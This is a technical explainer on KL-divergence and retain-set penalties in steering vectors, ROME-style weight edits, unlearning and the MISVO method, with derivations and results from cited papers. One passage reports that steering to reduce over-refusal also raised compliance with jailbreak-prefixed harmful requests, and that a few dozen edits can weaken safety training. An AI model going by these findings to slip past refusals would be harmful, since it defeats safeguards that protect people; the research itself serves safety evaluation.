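# KL-divergence and retain-set penalties for steering vectors, model edits and unlearning

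## Interventions, off-target damage and the retain penalty

Researchers add a KL penalty to the loss when they want to change a language model's behavior on some prompts and leave it alone on others. The penalty measures how far the changed model's predictions have moved from the original model's on a sample of prompts where nothing should change. It uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Researchers have used the penalty with steering vectors, rank-one edits of a model's weights, and unlearning.

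### What the interventions change

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence it computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model computes this distribution. Each token becomes a vector, every layer adds something to that vector, and the model computes the distribution from the last layer's vector at the final token. These intermediate vectors are the hidden activations, and they vary with the prompt. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt.

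A steering vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. While the model runs, the user adds the vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The effect ends when the user stops adding the vector. Many steering vectors are the average activation on prompts that show a trait minus the average on prompts that lack it. Others come from gradient descent, and only these can be trained with a penalty, because a difference of averages has no objective to add one to.

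A rank-one edit replaces a single weight matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input k, the layer now outputs Wk + a(b·k). The edit adds the vector a, scaled by how strongly the input aligns with b, so the output doesn't change for inputs perpendicular to b. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues, first uses an optimizer to search for the value that the layer should output for a given subject, then uses a formula to turn that value into the weight change.

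Unlearning usually changes far more weights. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) define its goal as removing the influence of chosen targets, and the abilities that go with them, while preserving performance on everything else. The forget set contains the texts whose content should be removed. Retraining the model from scratch without the forget set would be the clean solution, but it takes too much compute for large models, so practitioners adjust the finished model's weights with further gradient steps.

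### The common objective

In all three cases an optimizer adjusts some numbers, the intervention parameters φ: the components of a steering vector, the value vector behind a rank-one edit, or the weights that unlearning changes. With a KL penalty the objective takes the form

$$L(\phi) = L_{\text{target}}(\phi) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} D\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x),\, p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

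The target loss L_target is low when the model shows the wanted change. The retain set R contains the prompts on which the model's behavior should not change. For each of these prompts, p₀ is the reference distribution, which comes from the unmodified model frozen before the intervention, and p_φ is the modified model's distribution. D is the divergence between p₀ and p_φ, and the penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between wanted and unwanted change.

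In unlearning, this is one case of a more general objective, a forget term plus λ times a retain term, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still presents as typical. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists two common choices for the retain term, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain texts and the KL divergence from a reference model on those texts. The ordinary loss trains the model to predict the actual words of the text, while the KL penalty trains it to match the unmodified model's predictions, including its mistakes.

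### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Each token's term is weighted by its probability under P, so a token that P almost never produces hardly counts, whatever probability Q gives it. The order of the two distributions therefore matters. Forward KL is KL(unmodified || modified), and reverse KL is KL(modified || unmodified).

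Suppose the unmodified model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the intervention changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956, or about 1.61 nats. Reverse KL is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039, or about 0.64 nats. If the model instead starts at (0.99, 0.01) and ends at (0.5, 0.5), forward KL is about 0.64 nats and reverse KL is about 1.61.

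Forward KL penalizes the modified model for lowering the probability of tokens that the unmodified model considered likely. If the second token in the example falls from 0.5 to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL only reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Reverse KL penalizes the modified model for giving high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the unmodified model. If a token rises from one in a million to one half, and one other token has the remaining probability, reverse KL is about 6.2 nats and forward KL is about 0.69.

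Researchers use both directions of KL divergence. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) uses forward KL to measure damage from edits, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning benchmark, uses it in training. Meng and colleagues use the reverse direction, with the edited model first. A divergence of 0.6 may therefore correspond to quite different changes in different papers.

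### Where damage can appear

Off-target damage is any unwanted change on prompts that the intervention was not meant to affect. Meng and colleagues use the edit "the Space Needle is in Paris" as an illustration. Damage from this edit can appear in at least four places, each shown below with an invented prompt.

| Place | Prompt | Unmodified model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other statements about the subject | "In metres, the height of the Space Needle is" | 184 | 330, the height of the Eiffel Tower |
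| Similar subjects | "Tourists who want to see Pike Place Market should fly to" | Seattle | Paris |
| Prompts of similar wording | "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" | Berlin | Paris |
| General abilities | "Seventeen plus twenty-six equals" | forty-three | a wrong number, or gibberish |

Any one of these can go wrong while the others stay correct. An edit that makes the model treat the Space Needle as a second Eiffel Tower can make it get the height wrong but still place Pike Place Market in Seattle. If the edit ties Seattle as a whole to Paris, the model places the market in Paris but still places the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" after every "is in the city of" makes the model place the gate in Paris too, but it may still answer the question about tourists correctly because that question is worded differently. A weight change large enough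 to disturb unrelated computations can cause arithmetic errors even if the model still places the other landmarks correctly.

An edit should also change some other statements about the subject, so the line between intended changes and off-target damage is not sharp. For example, "The Space Needle is in the country of" should yield "France" after the edit. Liu and colleagues point to the same difficulty in unlearning, where deciding what is in scope requires working out when one fact logically implies another.

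Experiments confirm that an edit can leave accuracy on unrelated questions almost unchanged while damaging answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on single facts. The edited models answered 23.2% of randomly drawn unrelated questions correctly, against 24.2% for the unedited model. The researchers also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still true. The share of these prompts where the true answer remained more probable than the newly inserted one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) cites earlier evidence that edits can also disturb other statements about the same subject.

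The wording of the test prompts also affects how much damage is measured. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues took the prompts about similar subjects and put the edited statement in front of each, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the share of prompts where the true answer still ranked above the inserted one fell from 0.79 to 0.33 for ROME and from 0.79 to 0.54 for a fine-tuning method that caps the size of each weight change. MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, scored highest on the plain prompts with 0.82 but only 0.40 on the longer ones, so the added sentence changed which method looked safest. Part of every drop comes from the added sentence itself, because the unedited model also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63.

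Their KL measurements show a similar pattern. The divergence grew about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for the capped fine-tuning. These ratios are more useful than the absolute values, which appear to be too small. The printed divergence for ROME on the longer prompts is 0.000018, but the average gap between the probabilities of the true and the inserted answer moved by 0.23 on the same prompts, which implies a divergence of at least 0.026 nats. The code most likely averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing over it as the formula does.

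General abilities seem to hold up for longer, at least under most methods. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) finds that existing methods preserve them for up to a few dozen edits, but that many more edits can badly disrupt them. It also finds that a few dozen edits are enough to weaken safety training. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, by contrast, reports that a few edits can make a model collapse. The field's usual check, called locality, tests knowledge unrelated to the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that this check is too narrow to catch the full range of side effects.

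Unlearning can also cause off-target damage. Maini and colleagues made a model forget some invented authors and then tested it on other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. In one representative run, performance dropped sharply on the other invented authors, dropped less on real authors and stayed nearly unchanged on world facts, so the damage shrank with distance from the forgotten material. In runs that went badly, the model produced gibberish on everything.

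Steering often has no single target fact or subject, so a different division is more useful. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines specificity as the extent to which steering changes only what it should, and distinguishes three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behavior closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it also preserves this related behavior when the prompts shift, for instance under attack.

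Goyal and Daumé mainly consider a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make it comply with those while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five steering methods in versions that took harmful requests into account, mostly by adding such requests, paired with refusals, to the training examples. Those examples serve much the same purpose as a retain set. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety score for plain harmful requests fell by at most 0.10 from a baseline of 0.97. When the same kind of request had a jailbreak prefix, text written to get around refusals, the score fell by 0.19 to 0.30 from a baseline of 0.55.

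Goyal and Daumé explain this by the geometry of the activations they examined, where harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lie close to harmless requests. A vector that raises compliance with the harmless requests therefore also raises it with the prefixed harmful ones. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and whether the effect is as large in bigger models is an open question. The result matters for retain penalties because good behavior on the protected prompts did not carry over to the same requests with a jailbreak prefix.

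### Why the target loss does not settle the choice

A target loss alone does not penalize any of this damage. A steering vector for an 8-billion-parameter model has about four thousand components, and the wanted change may involve a few dozen prompts, so a great many vectors will produce that change about equally well.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this in terms of the Jacobian J, the matrix describing how each output score responds to a small change in each component of the activation. To first order, steering with v shifts the output scores by αJv. If J has a nonzero direction u with Ju = 0, then v and v + u produce the same shift, as do infinitely many other vectors. The proof holds only in this linear approximation. In experiments on two models, they added random vectors of length one at right angles to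 v and found negligible differences in the steered trait (average effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13, where 0.2 is the customary threshold). This is limited support, since a random vector of length one may be too small to matter, and classifiers that score politeness or formality would not detect damage elsewhere.

A retain penalty matters because J depends on the prompt. A direction u can have no effect on the target prompts and a large effect on others. The target loss is then the same for v and v + u, and only a term computed on other prompts can distinguish them.

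Weight edits with near-perfect success on the target can do very different amounts of damage elsewhere. On GPT-J, plain fine-tuning and ROME both made the inserted fact more probable than the true one in at least 99.9% of cases. On similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in 10.3% of cases after fine-tuning and 78.9% after ROME, compared with 83.0% in the unedited model. The comparison doesn't show how much ROME's KL penalty contributed, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

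Adding the penalty requires choosing the retain prompts, the penalty weight λ, and where to measure the divergence. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) points out that in unlearning, a retain loss covers only a subset of what the model should keep, so it does not penalize damage outside that subset. The weight λ must be large enough to limit the damage but small enough to allow the wanted change. To measure the divergence, one can compare next-token distributions at a single position or along a whole text, or compare hidden activations.

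## How a KL penalty acts during optimization

When optimization starts from the unmodified model, a KL penalty has no effect on the first step. Let u be the change in the intervention parameters from the values that leave the model unchanged. For a steering vector, u is the vector itself. At u = 0, the modified and unmodified models give identical next-token distributions, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum of zero. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so the penalty's gradient is zero there.

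The gradients show the same thing. A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Let p₀ and p_u be the distributions before and after the intervention, and let δ_w be the change in token w's logit. The derivative with respect to δ_w is p_u(w) − p₀(w) for forward KL and p_u(w)(δ_w − δ̄) for reverse KL, where δ̄ is the average logit change under p_u. Both derivatives are zero before the intervention changes any logits.

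The first step therefore follows the target loss alone. From the second step on, the penalty's gradient opposes the drift from the original model, and at first it grows roughly in proportion to the size of that drift. The optimizer settles where the gradient of the target loss and λ times the gradient of the penalty cancel, so some drift remains at any finite λ, but a larger λ reduces it. With a high learning rate, the first step can move the parameters far before the penalty has any effect. The penalty does act from the first step if the optimizer starts away from the original model, for example from a steering vector computed as a difference of averages.

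### The second-order form

For small changes the penalty has a simple shape. Inserting the softmax formula into forward KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_u) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\delta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\delta]$$

where the averages run over tokens, weighted by their probability under the unmodified model. Replacing e^δ with 1 + δ + δ²/2, and expanding the logarithm to the same order, cancels the terms linear in δ and leaves

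$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\delta^2] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\delta]^2\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(\delta)$$

To second order, the divergence is half the variance of the logit changes under the unmodified distribution. Reverse KL has the same second-order term, so the two directions differ only from the third order on. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and therefore no penalty, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output.

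To get a formula in u, one needs to know how the intervention moves the logits. A vector added just before the output layer moves them by exactly δ = Wu, where W is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. For an intervention further back, δ ≈ Ju, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the intervention parameters. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F u, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_0) - p_0 p_0^\top\big)J$$

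F is the Fisher matrix, averaged over the retain prompts when there are several. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this form for steering at intermediate layers. *RSAVQ* (2025), a paper on compressing model weights, derives it for weight changes, again with no first-order term. The gradient of the quadratic is Fu, which is zero at the start and grows in proportion to the drift.

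### Likely and rare tokens

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the first logit by 0.5 changes them to about 0.794, 0.138 and 0.069. The variance of the logit changes is 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0525, and half of this is the quadratic estimate of the KL, 0.026 nats. The estimate is slightly higher than the exact forward KL of 0.024 and the exact reverse KL of 0.022.

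For the same shift to a token of probability 0.001, the variance is 0.5² × 0.001 × 0.999, and the estimated KL divergence falls to 0.000125 nats, about 210 times less. In general, the KL divergence from shifting a single logit scales with p(1 − p), which is close to p for a rare token.

| Token's starting probability | Logit change | Quadratic estimate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
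| 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | +0.5 | 0.00012 | 0.00015 | 0.00018 |
| 0.7 | +5 | 2.6 | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | +5 | 0.012 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

For small changes, then, a KL penalty protects likely tokens far more than rare ones. The last two rows show that this no longer holds for large changes. A shift of 5 takes the rare token from 0.001 to about 0.13, and reverse KL is then higher for the rare token than for the likely one. The quadratic estimate is about 40 times too low here because it still weights the rare token by its old probability.

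Forward KL gives no comparable protection against making a rare token rarer. Lowering the logit of the 0.001 token by 5 cuts its probability by a factor of about 150 but adds only 0.004 nats of forward KL. The same shift on the 0.7 token adds 2.3 nats. If a model has learned a fact only weakly, so that the right answer has a low probability on the retain prompt, an intervention can remove that answer with almost no increase in the penalty.

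### Comparison with a norm penalty

A simpler way to limit an intervention is to penalize its squared length, ½‖u‖². This penalty also has zero gradient at the start, but it depends only on the intervention's length, not its direction. An intervention that rearranges the likely tokens is therefore penalized as much as one of the same length that doesn't change the output.

A norm penalty and a KL penalty lead to different solutions. Suppose the target loss falls equally fast along two perpendicular directions, and the Fisher matrix F has the value 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. With a norm penalty, the solution moves equally far along both. With a KL penalty, it lies along F⁻¹g, where g is the direction in which the target loss falls fastest, so it moves 100 times as far along the second direction as along the first. For the same total fall in the target loss, the KL solution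 causes about 1/25 as much divergence on the retain prompts, although its vector is 40% longer.

Real models are much more uneven than this. Wang and colleagues computed the exact Fisher matrix at four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 components. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue was between 49 and 95 million. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the matrix, was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For two 8-billion-parameter models with 4,096-component activations, the medians were between 3 and 6, but those figures come from an approximation that kept only 50 directions.

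The practical gain is smaller than these ratios suggest. Wang and colleagues steered the three models toward a different verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", and measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. They compared steering with the Fisher matrix to steering with the identity matrix, which amounts to a norm penalty, in cases where both reached the same target. The median divergence was 1.3 times higher with the identity matrix on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times higher on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times higher on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers, and at the deepest layers tested in those models the difference was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute the size of the gain to how widely the target direction spreads over directions that increase the divergence by different amounts. If the target direction lies along a single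 eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, the two penalties give the same result.

These comparisons penalize or minimize all movement of the distribution, including the movement that steering is meant to cause. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) shows that minimizing total forward KL can still minimize the unwanted movement. If the distribution splits into a part that expresses the concept and a part for everything else, the total splits into one term for each part. Fixing the amount of wanted change makes the first term constant, so minimizing the total minimizes the second. The result applies to steering at the output layer, and Wang and colleagues extend it to earlier layers, where it holds to second order.

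Unlike the quadratic estimate, a norm can give a guaranteed upper bound on KL. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) writes forward KL as an exact integral over the path from the old logits to the new ones, and derives from it that KL ≤ ¼‖δ‖² for changes of any size. The bound is loose. For a shift of 0.5, it is 0.0625 nats for any token, while the exact KL is 0.024 for a likely token and 0.00015 for a rare one.

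### Minimally Invasive Steering

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization), a steering method built on the Fisher penalty. MISVO searches for a better response to a single prompt. An external evaluator, such as a reward model trained on human preferences or a set of unit tests, scores each finished response. MISVO keeps the language model frozen and, at each position t of the response, adds a separate steering vector u_t to the activation just before the output matrix W.

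The usual objective would be the expected reward minus λ times the reverse KL between the steered and unmodified distributions over whole responses. Its gradient is hard to estimate, because a vector at one position changes which tokens come next, and so changes the contexts in which all later divergences arise. Estimates of that indirect effect from sampled responses are noisy. Entesari and colleagues replace the KL term with its quadratic form and maximize

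$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_u}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_u is the steered model, and T is the maximum response length. The matrix F̄_t is the Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over responses from the unmodified model.

The algorithm starts with every u_t at zero and repeats the same steps N times. It samples K responses from the steered model and scores them. For each response it subtracts the average reward of the other K − 1, which gives an advantage a_i that is positive for better-than-average responses. It then updates all positions at once:

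$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, W^\top\big(e_{i,t} - p_{i,t}\big) - \lambda \bar F_t u_t\right)$$

The vector e_{i,t} is one at response i's token at position t and zero elsewhere, and p_{i,t} is the steered model's distribution at that position. The first term raises the probability of tokens from good responses and lowers the probability of tokens from bad ones. The second term is the penalty, which is zero in the first round because u_t is still zero. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring response from any round.

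The algorithm saves computation in two ways. The first round's responses come from the unmodified model, so the algorithm uses them to estimate F̄_t and keeps that estimate for all later rounds. It also computes v = Wu_t, subtracts the mean of v from each component, multiplies the result by the token's probability, and applies Wᵀ. This avoids building the Fisher matrix and needs no gradients through the transformer's layers.

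### The accuracy of the frozen Fisher matrix

At a fixed context, the gradient of reverse KL is exactly F(u)u, where F(u) is the Fisher matrix of the steered distribution. MISVO uses the matrix of the unmodified model instead. Entesari and colleagues bound the gap between their penalty gradient and the gradient of the full KL over responses:

$$\big\|\nabla_{u_t}\mathrm{KL} - \bar F_t u_t\big\| \;\le\; 3B^3\|u_t\|^2 + \sqrt{V}\,B^3\|u_t\|\sum_{\tau<t}\|u_\tau\| + B^3\sum_{\tau>t}\|u_\tau\|^2$$

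B is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The first term bounds the error from computing the Fisher matrix at zero steering, the second bounds the error from using contexts written by the unmodified model, and the third bounds the error from ignoring the effect on later tokens. Every term is quadratic in the steering vectors, while the penalty gradient is linear in them, so halving all the vectors halves the gradient and cuts the error bound to a quarter.

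The theorem is about small vectors, and Entesari and colleagues say that it does not guarantee accuracy for large ones or over many rounds. Their experiments used large vectors, with a combined length of about 340 in one set of runs, or about 15 per position if spread evenly over the maximum of 512 positions. Once ‖u_t‖ exceeds 1/(3B), the first error term alone is larger than the penalty gradient can ever be. At a length of 15, the bound is informative only if B is below about 0.02, which would be very small for an output matrix. The theorem therefore explains why the method starts in the right direction, but the evidence for the final vectors comes from the experiments.

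In the rare-token example, after a shift of 5, the exact gradient of reverse KL with respect to that token's logit is 0.56. The frozen matrix gives 0.005, over a hundred times less, because it still uses the token's original low probability. A frozen Fisher penalty is therefore weakest against promoting tokens to which the unmodified model gave low probability, which is where reverse KL is supposed to be strong. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this error on GPT-2 Small by recomputing the matrix after every step.

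The quadratic form may be more reliable for choosing a step's direction than for estimating its KL. Wang and colleagues also derived a radius within which the quadratic estimate is reliable, then tested steps that exceeded it by median factors of 82 to 1,183 in a small synthetic softmax model. The Fisher direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the direction that actually minimized KL. The radius is a worst-case figure, so exceeding it does not imply a large error, and the synthetic model is far simpler than a transformer.

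### What the experiments found

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The preference task used 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and a small reward model scored the responses. The code task used 120 programming problems from MBPP+, with responses scored by the share of unit tests passed. They ran it on all but the largest model. They compared MISVO with two baselines, best-of-N and AISP. Best-of-N samples the same number of responses from the unmodified model and keeps the best. AISP also adds vectors before the output matrix, but finds them by trying random perturbations and weighting them by reward. Each method used 256 responses per prompt on the two smaller models and 1,024 on the two larger ones.

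| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP, Gemma3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP, Llama-3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP, Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+, Gemma3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+, Llama-3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

The figures are means over three random seeds, and the AISP column gives the better of two settings on the code task. The authors count six of the seven settings as wins for MISVO, but the last row is a tie with best-of-N. The margins on code are small compared with the variation between seeds, which was 2.7 points for MISVO on the smallest model. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so higher scores need not mean better responses. MISVO also took twice as long per prompt as best-of-N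 on the smallest model and used almost three times the memory.

A further test on the smallest model compared MISVO with versions that had no penalty, a norm penalty, or a direct KL penalty. The divergence is reverse KL summed over all tokens of a response, computed on contexts that the unmodified model wrote for the same prompt.

| Method | Reward | Length of u | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
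| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Norm penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, and the reward did not fall. Shorter vectors account for only part of this. If KL grew with the square of the length, shortening the vectors from 475 to 340 would have lowered it to about 83 nats, but the measured value was 47.5. The penalty seems to have changed the vectors' direction too, although the square law is only a rough guide at this size. The difference in reward between 9.60 and 9.31 is weak evidence, since the test had 100 prompts and rewards varied by more than 3 points between prompts.

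The norm penalty did worse on reward, but the comparison used only one weight for each penalty, so it does not show which is better. The norm penalty's weight kept the vectors so short that the model hardly changed. A smaller weight would have allowed more change, and perhaps more reward. A fair test would vary both weights and compare the rewards at equal divergence. Wang and colleagues come closer to this because they hold the intended change fixed.

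Oddly, the direct KL penalty gave both lower reward and higher KL than its approximation. Noise in the gradient estimate is a plausible cause, but Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause. In another of their tests, on 500 prompts with one seed, reward also fell as the approximation became more faithful. It was 9.26 with the fully frozen Fisher matrix, 9.06 with contexts from the steered model, and 8.92 when the token probabilities were also updated. They do not report KL for these versions, so the frozen matrix may have scored higher simply because it restrained the model less.

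### Divergence on the steered prompt and damage elsewhere

MISVO measures the divergence only on the prompt it steers. This limits distortion of the responses to that prompt, such as a drift into text that the unmodified model would almost never write. A low value doesn't show whether responses to other prompts are distorted. This is harmless for MISVO, because it finds new vectors for every prompt and discards them afterwards. Someone who trains one steering vector for general use, or edits the weights, also needs to measure the divergence on other prompts.

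Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that a model's KL divergence on a new task is correlated with how much it forgets of other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on a new task (mathematics, science questions or tool use), by reinforcement learning and by supervised training. Forward KL on the new task predicted the drop in performance on unrelated benchmarks with an R² of 0.71, so it accounted for 71% of the variation.

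In a toy version, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothing and then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. KL on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing. They also built training labels that let the network reach full accuracy with the least possible KL, and training on these caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. That makes it more likely that low KL helped the toy network retain what it had learned.

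The toy experiment also tested the size of the weight change as a predictor. The best version weighted the change by a Fisher matrix computed on the old task, but its R² was only 0.58. This measure is close to the quadratic estimate of KL on a retain set, and fine-tuning probably moved the weights too far for that estimate to be accurate.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting in language models. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. Neither work studied steering vectors or rank-one edits. The link may also weaken once KL on certain prompts becomes part of the objective, because the optimizer can then lower KL on those prompts without lowering it elsewhere.

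### Directions that cost nothing

A penalty on a retain set of other prompts constrains only the directions that change the model's output distribution on those prompts. If moving along u leaves the logits of every retain prompt unchanged, or shifts all of a prompt's logits by the same constant, then uᵀFu = 0. The penalty and its gradient are both zero along that direction, however much it changes the model's behavior on prompts outside the set.

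The penalty also pushes the optimizer toward directions to which the retain prompts are insensitive. In the earlier example with two directions, the second was of this kind, and the KL solution moved almost entirely along it, about twice as far as the norm solution did. If that direction matters on some prompt outside the retain set, the damage there is about four times larger than under a norm penalty, even though the divergence measured on the retain set is 25 times smaller.

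There may be many directions in which a change barely increases the KL penalty. The effective ranks for the 8-billion-parameter models suggest that one position in one prompt strongly constrains about five directions out of 4,096. If so, ten such positions strongly constrain at most about fifty. The approximation behind those ranks may understate them, but even if the true number were several times higher, changes in most of the space would still add little to the penalty.

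A direction with zero penalty under the quadratic form can still change the model's output when the step is large, because the logits do not respond linearly. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* bounds the divergence for a vector whose linear effect on the logits is zero. Only a term in the fourth power of the steering strength remains, so the divergence can stay negligible at small strengths and then rise quickly. An exact KL penalty on the retain prompts would reflect this rise, but a frozen Fisher penalty would not.

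Experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest how much a vector can change without much effect on a given test's results. They extracted vectors for five traits in two ways, as a difference of averages and as the direction of greatest variation. The two vectors for each trait pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores for the trait differed little. One pair pointed partly in opposite directions, so its similar scores may mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

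Averaging a KL penalty over a large retain set can also hide the loss of behavior that matters to only a few texts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) ranked weight directions by the curvature of the loss, averaged over a body of text. Directions that matter to many texts have high average curvature, while a direction that matters only to one memorized passage has low average curvature. Removing the low-curvature parts of the weights mainly suppressed the recitation of memorized text and left general abilities largely intact. A KL penalty averaged over general text would have been small for the same removal.

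One partial remedy is to add a small norm penalty to the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues do the equivalent when they add a small multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix to make it invertible. Every direction is then penalized, so the optimizer no longer moves far in a direction with no KL penalty for a tiny improvement in the target loss. The norm term limits movement in these directions, but it doesn't identify which of them are harmful.

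## The essence term in rank-one model editing

ROME computes its KL penalty on a retain set of one prompt. For an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the prompt is "Space Needle is a", and the term penalizes changes in how the model continues it. Meng and colleagues added this term to limit essence drift, which occurs when an edit to one fact about a subject also changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. In this example, the edited model should still describe the Space Needle as a tower.

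### Locality losses in earlier editors

Earlier editors also used a KL term, but they computed it in a training phase, before any real edit. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) trains a model so that a few gradient steps can later correct one of its mistakes. During training, the procedure makes trial edits and computes how much they change the model's predictions in general:

$$L_{\text{loc}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, \theta_{\text{edit}})\big)$$

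Here θ is the weights before the trial edit and θ_edit is the weights after it. The full objective is the sum of the ordinary task loss, a term for the success of the edit, and this forward KL multiplied by a weight c_loc. The main task did not suffer in any of the paper's experiments when the edit and KL terms had small weights.

MEND, the editor in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small helper networks that convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. Its training loss is c_e·L_e + L_loc, where L_e is low when the edit succeeds and L_loc is a forward KL computed on a separate "locality" example. The adjustable weight c_e multiplies the edit loss, so raising it weakens the protection of unrelated behavior.

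ROME has no training phase. For each edit, it computes a reverse KL term on a prompt about the edited subject. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. Meng and colleagues estimate that MEND takes about a tenth of a second per edit, but only after hours or days of training.

### The three steps of ROME

Each layer of GPT-2 XL contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first produces an intermediate vector, and the second, W, turns that vector into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the intermediate vector is a key and the output is the value stored under it. Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes W in a single layer so that the key for one subject maps to a new value.

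"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes the experiment used to choose where ROME edits the model. Adding noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation to its original value at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the average probability to 15.0%. ROME therefore edits a middle layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, and uses the key and value at the subject's last token.

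ROME first finds the key k\*, which represents the subject across different contexts. It runs the model on 20 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the keys at the name's last token.

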